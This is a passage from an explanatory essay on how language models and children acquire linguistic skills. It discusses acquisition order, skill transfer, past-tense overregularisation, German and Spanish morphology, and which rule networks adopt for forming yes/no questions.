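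The 54 cases are weaker support than they seem. Suppose a model produces the correct "-ing" form for 80% of verbs and capitalises 80% of words correctly, and that success at one step is independent of success at the other. It will then get both steps right for 64% of verbs (0.8 × 0.8). Both components have reached the 80% threshold, but the composite will reach it only when accuracy on each step has risen to about 89%, the square root of 0.8. Any account on which the model uses both steps predicts this delay, whether the model gets "running" from a rule or from a list of verb forms. Even if success at the two steps isn't independent, a model that needs both can't get the composite right more often than it gets the harder step right.

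A model that doesn't use the steps would probably produce the same order. "RUNNING" is much rarer in ordinary text than "running", and "gninnur" hardly ever occurs, so a model that stores each answer separately would have fewer chances to learn the composites. If the rule about last place also applies here, a composite that the model never learns counts as following its components. The expected order is therefore about equally probable on all these accounts, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

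Inversions, where the composite comes first, are more informative. Either the model gets the answer without taking both steps, or the test of a component doesn't measure the step that the composite requires. Chance can also produce an inversion when a test is small. The test of spelling words backwards, for example, has only 20 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 75% would score above 80% about 23% of the time.

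All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter. The simple version uses a sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", whereas one of the composites uses a single word, "AFGHANISTAN", and requires its first letter in lower case. The sentence may be harder, so a model could fail the simple test and still be able to do the step that the composite needs. Other composites allow shortcuts. One requires the first letter of a word's Spanish translation, and in the example that Liu and colleagues give, "hello" and "hola" both begin with h. A model that copies the first letter of the English word without translating it will get this right, along with "hospital" and "animal". An experimenter could detect the shortcut by testing "dog", which becomes "perro".

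The researchers also looked inside the models for connections between tasks. For each task, they averaged a model's internal activity at the point where it begins its answer, using only questions it answered correctly, to get a single vector. They then predicted each composite's learning curve from the curves of the other tasks, relying mainly on those with similar vectors. For 26 composites, the squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. The predicted accuracy was off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. The method can only reconstruct a learning curve afterwards, because it needs a model that can already do the task.

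When the predictions used only the curves of simple tasks, the average error grew in all nine models, by 13.5 points overall. The squared correlation fell less, and rose in two models. The two measures can differ because a correlation compares only the shapes of curves, so a prediction that is half the true value at every checkpoint would have a squared correlation of 1. The simple tasks were therefore a fair guide to when a composite would improve, but less useful for predicting how good the model would be at it.

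Liu and colleagues call this gap a composition bottleneck. It might mean that the model has to learn separately how to put steps together, much as the theory with 21 axioms has a separate axiom for combining names with predicates. But the gap could also come from the way accuracies combine. If the steps are independent, the accuracy of the composite is the product of two curves. Their method instead adds weighted curves, so it may get the composite's accuracy wrong even if combining the steps requires no further learning.

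### Whether the order comes from the text or the learner

Even a perfectly stable order of acquisition might be little evidence of what the models have learned. A training text in Evans's language of 100 sentences might use the name a in half of its sentences and the name j in one out of a hundred. A learner with one state per name will understand the sentences about a first. A learner who stores every sentence separately will follow the same order, because each sentence about a also comes up more often in the text.

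In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found that models of many kinds go through the same early stages. They compared the predictions of more than 1,400 checkpoints with three simple measures: how common a word is, its *n-gram* probability, which depends on how often it follows the words just before it (the last four, in a 5-gram), and how similar it is in meaning to its context. In the first phase of training, the models' predictions came to resemble word frequencies. In the second they moved away from these and towards 5-gram probabilities, and in the third the changes slowed down. At the height of the first phase, the three measures together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the log-probabilities the models gave to words. That share later fell, most in the largest models, but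 it stayed above half.

The phases appeared in transformers and in two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of small models of all three designs correlated at 0.93 or higher. These models had read the same text in the same order, so the design made little difference, but the text could still be a cause. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive factor. This is plausible, because a learner sees any common word far more often than a particular sequence of five words. A plain table of counts, which is purely a list, would also become reliable for single words before long sequences.

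Other researchers give the learner more credit. Inspired by the consistent order in which children acquire grammar, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, tracked models' accuracy during training on each of the 67 kinds of contrast in the grammar test BLiMP. Four small GPT-2 models with different seeds were strong and weak on largely the same contrasts. A larger GPT-2's accuracies also correlated with theirs at more than 0.9 when the researchers compared models that predicted text equally well. Models trained on subtitles, news or web pages differed more at first from those trained on Wikipedia and books, but the difference shrank with training.

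Choshen and colleagues concluded that the training text explains only a small part of the similarity, and that the models share an *inductive bias*, a tendency to learn some generalisations rather than others that fit the same data. The two LLM360 models in the study by Liu and colleagues support this conclusion, since their orders correlated at 0.87 although one learned mainly from computer code and the other from prose. Still, all the texts in the grammar study were English, and even texts as different as subtitles and an encyclopedia contain more short sentences than long ones with several embedded clauses, and more common words than rare ones.

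The best evidence that the learner contributes to the order of acquisition is a comparison with 5-gram models. When a small GPT-2 reached the same average score as a 5-gram model built from the same text, the two could still be good at different contrasts. So the text and the average score together don't determine which contrasts a model handles well. But a 5-gram model can use only four preceding words, and some grammatical links are longer than that. The GPT-2 models may therefore resemble one another because they can all use longer contexts, even if they don't favour the same rules. Training on altered text would be a more direct test. If an experimenter made a rare construction more common than its usual rival and the order of learning reversed, the original order would have come largely from the text.

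The same study found that contrasts involving word forms mostly improved at similar stages. By Evans's argument, abilities that appear together may have a common cause. But these contrasts may also just depend on nearby words, which Choshen and colleagues found models rely on early in training.

Models can also go through the same phases and give different answers. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new Pythia models, so that each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights had ten seeds. With the exception of two runs at the largest size, which suffered sudden drops in performance, the runs went through similar learning phases, one from about step 1,000 to step 10,000 and another from there to step 100,000. The researchers also measured how often different seeds chose the same answers to multiple-choice questions, using a statistic that corrects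 for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, κ was about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards. In the grammar study, two sizes of GPT-2 had reached 0.83 on individual sentence pairs. If a question has four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same option 62.5% of the time. Two runs that knew the same half of the answers and guessed independently at the other half would agree just as often. We therefore can't tell from a κ of 0.5 whether the runs have learned the same things or different things.

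Agreement between seeds was highest, at about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models were only beginning to do better than guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all initially defaulted to the same wrong answers. They also warn that some early changes may be too consistent across seeds to show which internal mechanisms they are connected with, and suggest intervening in training. Likewise, if every run acquires ability A before ability B, no run shows how B would develop without A.

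### Training on one skill to help another

A stronger test of dependence is to train a model on one skill and measure how much less training it then needs for another. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) borrowed the idea from education research, where the psychologist Robert Gagné worked out which skills students need before they can solve linear equations. In the paper's definition, skill A supports skill B if a model needs no more training to learn B from an even mixture of A and B than from B alone. The test is demanding because examples of A replace half the examples of B, and must be at least as useful for learning B.

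In one experiment, a model with 125 million weights read a shuffled chain of statements, such as that r is 1, y is the opposite of r and b is the opposite of y. It then had to give the value of one letter. Giving the value of the first letter in the chain counted as the first skill, the second letter as the second skill, and so on. The model learned the third skill in 35.9% fewer training steps when trained on an even mixture of the first three skills than when trained on the third alone. Only a third of the mixture concerned the third skill, so the model needed about 21% as many examples of it.

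The benefit also appeared in more natural tasks. One model trained only on writing questions in Spanish. Another divided its training equally among four tasks: writing questions in Spanish, writing them in English, answering them in Spanish and answering them in English. The second model saw only a quarter as many examples of writing Spanish questions, but its final loss on that task was 4.1% lower.

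These results give evidence about what a model has learned that order alone does not. Practice on A can replace practice on B if both skills use the same internal state, but it shouldn't be able to if the model stores its answers for B separately. Chen, Roberts and colleagues also found signs of such shared states in the timing of learning. They grouped examples from the chains of letters by how the loss on each changed over ten training runs, which recovered the intended skills with 61% accuracy. Grouping examples by the similarity of their internal representations never did better than 39%. Examples that need the same skill therefore tend to improve together, but the match is loose even for a task designed to contain separate skills.

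Practice on one skill can speed up the learning of another that doesn't depend on it. In three-digit addition, a model learned to give the ones digit in 32% fewer training steps when half of its examples asked for the tens digit, even though the ones digit can be worked out without the tens. The tens digit depends on whether the ones add up to ten or more, so practice on it may also teach the network to read the ones column. If so, the two skills share a component, though neither is a step in the other.

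The benefit can also be quite unspecific. Chen, Roberts and colleagues sorted several datasets into skills and drew an arrow from each skill to every skill it supported. With Alpaca, a set of instructions sorted by type, 97.4% of the possible arrows were present. The figure was 42.7% for a set of tasks sorted by category and 3.9% for a collection of legal texts sorted by source. If someone sorts a dataset into groups at random, every group will support every other, because all the groups contain the same kind of material.

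An experimenter would therefore need a comparison to show that a model learns "RUNNING" by way of "running". One copy of a checkpoint could practise lowercase "-ing" forms while another practised plurals for the same length of time, and both could then learn uppercase "-ing" forms. If the first copy needs fewer examples, practising "-ing" forms gave it a benefit that practising plurals did not. Using different verbs in the two stages would also help show whether the model has learned a rule for "-ing" or a list of words, because only a rule should help with verbs it hasn't practised.

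## Comparison with how children learn language

Psychologists have long used verb endings to study whether children learn a rule or a list of words. Most English verbs form the past tense by adding -ed, but about 180, such as "come" and "go", are irregular. Children often say "came" at first, later start saying "comed", and eventually settle on "came" again. The share of irregular past tenses they get right falls with age and then recovers, a pattern psychologists call *U-shaped* development. They call errors like "comed" *overregularisation*.

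Children who say "comed" aren't copying their parents, who say "came". They also add -ed to verbs they invent, as in "broomed", and to verbs an experimenter makes up. When told that a man likes to rick, they will say that yesterday he "ricked". On the traditional explanation, a child first memorises "came" as a separate word, then works out the -ed rule from regular verbs and applies it too widely. If so, getting worse at irregular verbs is a sign that the child has learned a rule.

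### A network without an explicit rule

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland showed that a network with no explicit rule could go through the same stages. *Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990) describes how it worked. One layer of units represented the sounds of a verb's stem and another the sounds of its past tense, and every unit in the first had a weighted connection to every unit in the second. Each unit stood for a short sequence of sound features, so verbs that sounded alike switched on many of the same units. What the network learned about one verb therefore carried over to others in proportion to how many units they shared, as with the coffee phrases in the earlier calculation.

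Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten of the most frequent verbs, only two of them regular, ten times each. They then added 410 verbs, bringing the share of regular verbs to 80%, and trained it on the whole set 190 times. The network had learned the first ten verbs correctly, but it began to overregularise the irregular ones as soon as they added the new verbs, and then slowly recovered.

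A much simpler network shows how this can happen. It has one weight that all verbs share and a separate weight for each verb, and its output for a verb is the sum of the two. It adds -ed if the output is positive and uses the irregular form if the output is negative. The targets are +1 for regular verbs and −1 for irregular ones, all weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.002. The first row of the table gives the output for "come" when the network masters ten verbs, eight of them irregular, before it trains on all 420. The second row gives the output for "come" when the network trains on all 420 from the start.

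| Passes through the 420 verbs | 0 | 1 | 3 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten verbs first | −1.00 | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.58 |
| All verbs from the start | 0 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.31 | −0.41 |

In the first row, the network switches from "came" to "comed" on the second pass, because the new verbs are mostly regular and push the shared weight upwards. It switches back to "came" on the 69th pass, once the weight for "come" has moved far enough in the other direction. In the second row, the network produces "comed" until the 234th pass and "came" from then on. It ends up with the same competence, but without a U-shape, because it has no early period of correct answers. The U-shape in the first row comes from the training schedule.

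The shared weight helps cause the response to every verb, so it is a common cause in Evans's sense even though nobody wrote it down as a rule. The argument over the past tense was therefore partly about rules and lists, and partly about whether regular and irregular forms come from a single system or from a rule and a separate memory.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a critique of the network in 1988. Rumelhart and McClelland had justified their schedule by assuming that a child's vocabulary expands suddenly around when overregularisation begins. Pinker and Prince replied that the spurt usually comes at about 18 months, more than a year before these errors begin. In samples from three children, regular verbs made up about half of the verb vocabulary before, during and after the first errors. Counting repetitions, only 20 to 30% of the verbs that parents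 used were regular. The linguist Geoffrey Sampson objected that small samples miss rare verbs, which are mostly regular, so the children's vocabularies may have changed more than the samples show.

Pinker and Prince also found that the network hadn't learned the past tense very well. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) reports their estimate that it preferred the correct form for about 67% of verbs. It sometimes turned "ping" into "pang" and produced blends such as "ated". The blends are weaker evidence against it than the other errors, because children produce some too. Of the 804 errors Marcus and colleagues counted, 117 added -ed to an irregular past tense, though 95 of these came from one boy.

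### How often children say "comed"

Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in language acquisition*, replaced impressions of the U-shape with counts from 11,521 irregular past tenses in the recorded speech of 83 children. They calculated each child's overregularisation rate by dividing the number of forms like "comed" by the total of those forms and correct irregular past tenses. They excluded sentences like "Yesterday I come", because a child who leaves the tense unmarked hasn't chosen between the two forms. The median rate was only 2.5%.

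A low average could hide a short period in which a child gets nearly everything wrong. A child who overregularised 96% of the time for one month and never in the other 28 would average 3.3%. The 1990 version of the study, with 69 children, checked for this in the four whose speech it followed most closely. Adam's rate was 6% in his worst month, Sarah's was 12% and Eve's was 21%. Even Abe, whose overall rate of 23% was by far the highest, reached only 50%, so the errors existed alongside the correct forms rather than replacing them.

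Since one system can produce a U-shape as well as two, its existence doesn't favour either account. Researchers therefore turned to how deep the dip is, when it starts and what brings it on. The 1992 monograph proposed that remembering "came" blocks the -ed rule, and that a child says "comed" only when memory fails:

overregularisation rate for a verb = 1 − probability of retrieving its irregular form

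This explains why the rate is low and why children make fewer errors on irregular forms that their parents use often. But a single network can also explain the frequency effect, because practising a verb strengthens whatever is specific to that verb.

Other findings in the monograph are harder to reconcile with Rumelhart and McClelland's explanation. Errors did not increase with the number or proportion of regular verbs in the parents' speech, the child's speech or the child's vocabulary. They began at about the time children started reliably marking the past tense of regular verbs. Children were also less likely to overregularise a verb if it sounded like other irregular verbs, but no more likely to do so if it sounded like regular ones. A network that generalises by similarity should show both effects. This asymmetry is probably the monograph's best evidence for a separate rule, because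 it depends less on knowing which verbs a child has heard than the vocabulary counts do.

Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, argued that overall rates of overregularisation would be low for most children even if they treated "comed" as a genuine alternative to "came". Maratsos found evidence that Abe, Adam and Sarah had substantial periods of overregularisation. Abe's counts show how an overall rate can mislead. Five verbs, "get", "say", "make", "see" and "find", make up 1,057 of his 2,187 irregular past tenses. He overregularised these 8% of the time and the other 61 verbs 37% of the time. He said "comed" or "camed" instead of "came" on 54 of 73 occasions. If he did so only when his memory failed, it failed about three times in four for one of the most common verbs in English, which is hard to believe, although Abe was an unusual child.

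### Modern networks and the past tense

Kirov and Cotterell returned to the dispute with an encoder-decoder, in which one recurrent network processes the sounds of the stem in order and another produces the past tense. They trained the model for 100 passes on part of a set of about 4,000 verbs and tested it on the rest. It gave the correct form for 98.9% of the unseen regular verbs but only 28.6% of the unseen irregular ones. All its errors on the irregular verbs were overregularisations such as "throwed", and speakers who don't know that a verb is irregular would also add -ed. It also produced "slung" from "sling", presumably by analogy with "fling" and "cling".

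The training verbs stayed the same throughout, and the irregular verbs as a group showed no clear U-shape, as expected from the second row of the table. Individual verbs, however, switched between regular and irregular forms. The network produced "clinged" after 5 passes, "clung" after 11 and "clinged" again after 14, and switched several more times before settling on "clung". Abe's use of "won" and "winned" also varied from month to month. His variation could be due to chance because there are so few recordings of each verb, whereas the network's switches reflect real changes in its weights.

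The replies focused on how people treat invented verbs. Maria Corkery and colleagues found in 2019 that such networks matched speakers' judgements poorly. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) gives the correlations as 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. It also reports a 2020 study of German by Kate McCurdy and colleagues, in which the networks gave about 80% of invented nouns the plural ending -e, while speakers chose it for 45%.

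In English, a learner that has the past-tense rule and one that prefers the most common ending will both add -ed to new verbs. German plurals are a useful test because no ending has a majority, and speakers extend several of them to new nouns. Beser's *Falling Through the Gaps* (2021) found that transformers, like the older recurrent networks, reproduced the distribution of endings in their training data. Both kinds of network also produced first-person forms for Russian verbs that lack one. There are 63 verbs with this kind of gap, including the verb for "to vacuum", and Russian speakers are uncomfortable with any first-person form of it. But the networks had no option to decline, so these outputs don't show that they would classify the forms as acceptable.

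In *How do we get there?*, Ma and Gao (2022) tested whether transformers distinguish regular from irregular verbs by varying their training data. In one version, irregular verbs appeared as often as they do in real text and each regular verb appeared once, so 92% of the examples were irregular. The models still gave the correct form for at least 93% of unseen regular verbs. A learner that relied on the number of examples should have done much worse, so the number of different verbs that took -ed mattered more. This weakens Pinker and Prince's point that parents mostly use irregular verbs.

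Ma and Gao regard the effect of the number of different verbs as a sign of symbolic learning, in which a model represents the abstract categories "regular" and "irregular". This doesn't follow, because in the simple network above every additional regular verb also pushes the shared weight upwards. They nevertheless concluded that transformers are not good models of human speakers. People produced some irregular forms for all but one of 58 invented verbs, whereas one of the best-fitting models produced only regular forms for 27 of them and another did so for 36. Across all settings, the models' correlation with how often people produced the regular forms ranged from −0.19 to 0.70, so a good match from a single setting is weak evidence that transformers resemble human speakers.

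### Extending a Spanish pattern

Some Spanish verbs use a special stem in the first-person present and throughout the present subjunctive. "Salir" (to leave) has "sales" for "you leave" but "salgo" for "I leave", and the subjunctive "salgas" also uses "salg-". About 7% of verbs follow this pattern, and nothing in their sound or meaning explains it. In a 2015 experiment by Andrew Nevins and colleagues, speakers read invented forms such as "llutes" (you) and "lluso" (I), then supplied the subjunctive. Under the pattern, the subjunctive would use "llus-", the stem of the "I" form, but speakers chose that form's stem in only 33% of their answers.

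Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues gave the same verbs to transformers trained on Spanish verbs, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were irregular. The models produced the irregular stem in 49%, 44% and 43% of cases respectively. The researchers conclude that the pattern is learnable from the statistics of the language and that models extend it more than people do. But choosing between the two stems at random would give about 50%, so the models' scores alone are weak evidence that they learned the pattern. The speakers' 33% does show a preference for the regular stem.

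Models trained on the most natural mixture chose the irregular stem more often when an invented verb resembled real irregular ones, which is a better sign of learning. The researchers found no reliable effect like this in speakers, but they had only 749 human answers, compared with about 8,000 from each group of models. The speakers also saw whole sentences, while the models saw only verb forms. In an Italian experiment with a similar pattern, people who chose between two given forms picked the irregular one about 60% of the time. The Italian and Spanish speakers differed more from each other than the Spanish speakers did from the models. The languages differ, but the task may matter as much as whether the learner is a person or a network.

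### Children and adults

Most of these studies compare models with adults, who may generalise differently from children. In an experiment that *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) recounts, people learned an invented language in which some nouns took the regular ending "-ka" and others were exceptions. The 2025 study gave the same material to two OpenAI models. The figures are the percentages of answers with "-ka":

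| | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Adults used "-ka" about as often as they had encountered it, while children nearly always used it in one language and seldom in the other. The linguist Charles Yang's *tolerance principle* predicts such a switch. It holds that children adopt a rule covering N words only if it has at most N / ln N exceptions. For nine nouns the limit is about 4.1, so the rule can have four exceptions but not six.

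Under the principle, the point at which a child learns a rule depends on vocabulary, but in a different way from Rumelhart and McClelland's network. The principle conflicts with Pinker and Prince's counts. If half of a child's verbs are irregular, the formula allows an -ed rule only when the child knows seven verbs or fewer. Either the principle is wrong about the past tense, or the samples missed many regular verbs, as Sampson suspected.

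o3-mini behaved much like the adults. GPT-4o used "-ka" less than any other group, but its usage fell sharply when there were more exceptions, as the children's did. Neither result tells us how the models originally learned English, because both picked up the invented language from examples in the prompt and their weights didn't change.

### The order of words and grammar

*A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt, 2025) compares when children and small GPT-2 models learn roughly 300 common words. For children, a word counted as learned at the first age, in months, by which at least half of those in a large database had said it. For the models, the researchers tracked nine measures based on the word's probability in contexts where it belongs, contexts where it doesn't, or both, and counted the word as learned once a measure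 had nearly stopped changing. The smallest training set was 29 million tokens of speech to children, and the largest was about 600 million words of books, encyclopedia articles and subtitles.

No correlation between the models and the children exceeded 0.31, which corresponds to less than 10% of the variation. On one common measure, a word's frequency in the largest text explained 61% of the variation in when models learned it. For children, frequency alone explained 0.4%, while concreteness explained 26%. The models tended to learn concrete words later than abstract ones, whereas children tend to learn concrete words first.

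Part of this mismatch may come from what the researchers measured. A child who speaks in one- or two-word utterances has little use for "the", even if they understand it, whereas a language model has to predict "the" from the start. A measure can also stop changing while the model still uses the word badly. Training on speech to children didn't make the models learn more like children than training on the other texts did, but the speech to children was also the smallest dataset, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of language from the effect of the amount.

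Less data is available for comparing grammar, because there are fewer records of when children master particular constructions. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) asked whether children and language models go through similar stages, and Ficarra and colleagues count this among the studies that found specific differences. Even a close match between children and models could come partly from their input, as could the order that different models share.

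### Differences in input, perception and memory

Rumelhart and McClelland's network overregularised as children do, but without an explicit rule. This one example was enough to refute the widely held view that only such a rule could produce overregularisation. Showing that children learn in the same way as the network would have required evidence that their vocabularies change as its training set did.

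A network's failure to match the timing of children's overregularisation is also weak evidence about whether children use one system or two. The past-tense networks received correct pairs such as "come" and "came" from the beginning. A child has to pick these words out of speech, notice that they belong together and discover that English marks the past at all. Children start to overregularise at about the time they begin to mark the past reliably, so a network that never has to discover past marking can't reproduce that timing.

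Children may say "comed" because they sometimes fail to retrieve "came", a form they know. If so, a network that retrieves every trained form perfectly will not make this error. Experimenters could add small random disturbances to a trained network and see which errors it makes. The blocking account predicts mostly errors like "comed", especially for rarer verbs, rather than blends or wrong vowels. If a network without a separate rule made the same pattern of errors, that would weaken the case for two systems, although that case also rests on brain injuries that seem to affect regular and irregular verbs differently.

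Differences in input are easier to reduce. A typical 13-year-old may have encountered around 100 million words, and researchers can train models on that amount or less. *Baby Scale* (2026) studies models trained on the language that individual children received. The same design could be used to study Abe and Adam. Abe overregularised about ten times as often as Adam, and researchers could train a separate model on what each boy heard, then compare the models' errors. If the models differed in the same way, the boys' input would be a likely explanation. If they didn't, the difference might lie in the boys themselves, or in something they heard that wasn't recorded.

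## Which rule a model adopts when its training data fit several

When training data fit two rules equally well, the rule a network adopts reflects its inductive bias. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, give the example of a learner that is told a blue triangle is a "blick". If it then calls red triangles blicks, it prefers to generalise by shape, and if it calls blue squares blicks, it prefers colour. Experimenters can give every network the same data, whereas no two children hear the same speech.

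For two rules A and B, Bayes' theorem puts the reasoning this way:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

When both rules predict the training data perfectly, the likelihood ratio (the first ratio on the right) is 1, so the data don't change the learner's initial preference. Networks don't calculate these probabilities, but researchers follow the same logic when they train a network on cases where the rules agree and then test it on cases where they disagree.

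### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "can" or "will") to the front. The rule could be to move the first auxiliary in the sentence or to move the auxiliary of the main clause.

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main clause's auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The walrus can swim. | Can the walrus swim? | Can the walrus swim? |
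| The walrus will chase the seal that can swim. | Will the walrus chase the seal that can swim? | Will the walrus chase the seal that can swim? |
| The walrus that can swim will laugh. | Can the walrus that swim will laugh? | Will the walrus that can swim laugh? |

The first rule is *linear* because it depends only on the order of the words. The second is *hierarchical* because it depends on how the words group together. For example, "that can swim" belongs to "the walrus", so its auxiliary is not the main one. Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear questions like the one in the last row, yet all children learn the hierarchical rule. He concluded that people have an innate bias towards such rules. Others dispute how rare these questions are and whether the bias must be specific to grammar.

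Children take time to master such questions. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports a success rate of 38% for children between about three and four and a half, and 80% for older children up to nearly six. Young children may lose track of a long sentence, so their errors don't necessarily come from the linear rule.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen built their sentences from a vocabulary of 75 words. A marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether the network should repeat the sentence or turn it into a question. In the training data, sentences like the one in the last row appeared only with the marker for repetition. In the test, the network had to turn such sentences into questions.

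### The design of the network

Most of the networks in the study process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. The simple recurrent network (SRN), the GRU and the LSTM differ in how they update this summary. Some versions also have attention, which lets them use information from individual earlier words, selected by position or by content.

A second task was to put past-tense sentences into the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "swims" if the verb agrees with its subject and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. Again, the training data fitted both rules. The table shows how often networks gave the hierarchical answer on the test, as the median over 100 seeds:

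| Network | Questions | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| GRU without attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by position | 78% | 0% |
| SRN, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| LSTM, attention by position | 5% | 0% |
| Tree network, correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree network, wrong trees | 5% | 7% |

Changing only the type of attention reversed a GRU's preference on the question task. But a network with a general bias towards hierarchy would give hierarchical answers on both tasks, and no word-by-word network gave them on the verb task. Only a tree network did so on both. It combined words in the order set by a diagram of each sentence's grammar, which the researchers supplied, and it failed when the diagrams grouped the words wrongly. The tree network learned the linear question rule perfectly when its training data clearly supported that rule, so it was able to learn the linear rule but usually preferred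 the hierarchical one. McCoy, Frank and Linzen concluded that a learner may need built-in grammatical structure to generalise as people do.

The percentages for questions count only the first word, because most networks garbled the rest by confusing similar words or stopping early. This test is lenient, since following the rule also means deleting the right auxiliary and leaving the other words unchanged. The tree network with correct trees produced the entire question correctly 69% of the time, while every other network was close to 0%. The GRU that began 78% of its questions with the right word therefore hardly ever carried out the whole rule, although it may have made some of its mistakes in producing the words despite having learned the rule.

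Later work suggests that networks don't need to be given correct trees. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) gave networks a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. After training on plain sentences, some of these networks clearly preferred the hierarchical question rule, and they often got the whole question right. But a stack is well suited to nested clauses, so these networks still had built-in help, which came from their design instead of their training data.

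### One hundred copies of one model

The medians don't show how widely scores varied between seeds. The SRN with attention by content scored anywhere from 17% to 90% on questions. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) looked for similar variation in a model trained on natural text. They separately fine-tuned the same pretrained copy of BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

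On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. A diagnostic test then used pairs of sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Over the whole category of misleading overlaps, it ranged from 5% to 55%.

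The best copy could tell valid pairs from misleading ones to some extent, although its score of 55% was close to the 50% that guessing would earn. It wrongly accepted 45% of the misleading pairs, but like every other copy it accepted at least 93% of the overlapping pairs in which the second sentence does follow. The worst copy accepted 95% of the misleading pairs, much as a model would if it only checked for shared words.

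None of the copies fully grasped who did what to whom. A rule for identifying subjects and objects should have helped with passives as well as swaps, but no copy got more than 4% right on misleading passives, such as recognizing that "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor".

The differences between copies also show up in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later study in which Juneja and colleagues grouped the copies by *basin*, a region of weight settings where you can move from one copy to another without the loss rising much. This gave essentially the same two groups as sorting the copies by their accuracy on the misleading overlaps.

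The training data for this experiment weren't perfectly ambiguous, because they still included examples that contradict the shortcut. There were evidently too few of these to make every copy of the model abandon it. The standard score was almost useless for determining what a copy had learned, because copies that relied on the shortcut scored the same as copies that relied on it less.

### Rules that appear late

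Early studies found that transformers learned the linear rules on the question and verb tasks. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, argued that these studies had stopped training too soon. Researchers commonly stop when accuracy levels off on new sentences of the same kind as the training data. At that point, Murty and colleagues' best design averaged below 40% on the diagnostic questions and below 50% on the verbs. After 300,000 training steps, both averages had risen to around 80%.

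They called this *structural grokking*. Unlike a network that groks arithmetic, this one already handles new sentences of the familiar kind and continues to do so while it switches rules, so the change shows up only on the diagnostic sentences.

Murty and colleagues trained ten models, each from a different random seed, at each of five depths. Most models of intermediate depth came to generalise hierarchically, but very shallow or very deep ones seldom did. They counted a run as successful if its diagnostic accuracy ever passed 80%, so the count could include runs that later dropped below that level.

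They also measured how closely each network's internal processing resembled a computation that combines words along a tree. In all the networks, including those that never adopted the hierarchical rule, the best-matching trees came to resemble the correct grammar. Finding such trees inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses them to form questions.

### How the training data settle the choice

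*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) showed that some of the standard training data favour the hierarchical rule. The questions fit both rules, but the sentences models are trained to repeat include *centre-embedded* ones, in which a clause interrupts the main clause, as in "The walrus that can swim will laugh". When Qin and colleagues removed these, none of the 50 models they trained from different random seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When all the sentences to be repeated were centre-embedded, most models did.

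Repeating a sentence doesn't show which auxiliary to move. But these networks learned by predicting each next word, and keeping track of the walrus helps predict the verb after "The walrus that can swim". A network that reuses this skill for questions will tend towards the hierarchical rule. So some of what looked like inductive bias in the transformers was a response to evidence elsewhere in the data. The network's design still matters, because many of the networks McCoy, Frank and Linzen studied were trained to repeat similar sentences and still learned the linear rule.

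Qin and colleagues next varied the proportion of centre-embedded sentences. They measured how much a run wavered by its *total variation*, the average change in diagnostic accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart:

TV = (1/T) Σ |accuracyₜ − accuracyₜ₋₁|

T is the number of checkpoints, about 150 here. A single lasting switch from 0% to 100% gives a total variation of 0.67 percentage points, while a run that swings by 60 points at every checkpoint scores about 60. On the question task, every stable run ended at either 0% or 100%. When the training data contained 90% centre-embedded sentences and 10% of the simpler kind, some stable runs adopted one rule and some the other. Other runs kept fluctuating, even though their accuracy on familiar sentences was perfect throughout.

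Scores near 0% or 100% have little room to move, but another experiment suggests that this is not the only reason stability and commitment go together. When the centre-embedded sentences had fewer than five different grammatical structures, runs were stable without adopting either rule. They formed questions correctly for structures that appeared in training and failed on others. With roughly 5 to 20 structures the runs were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

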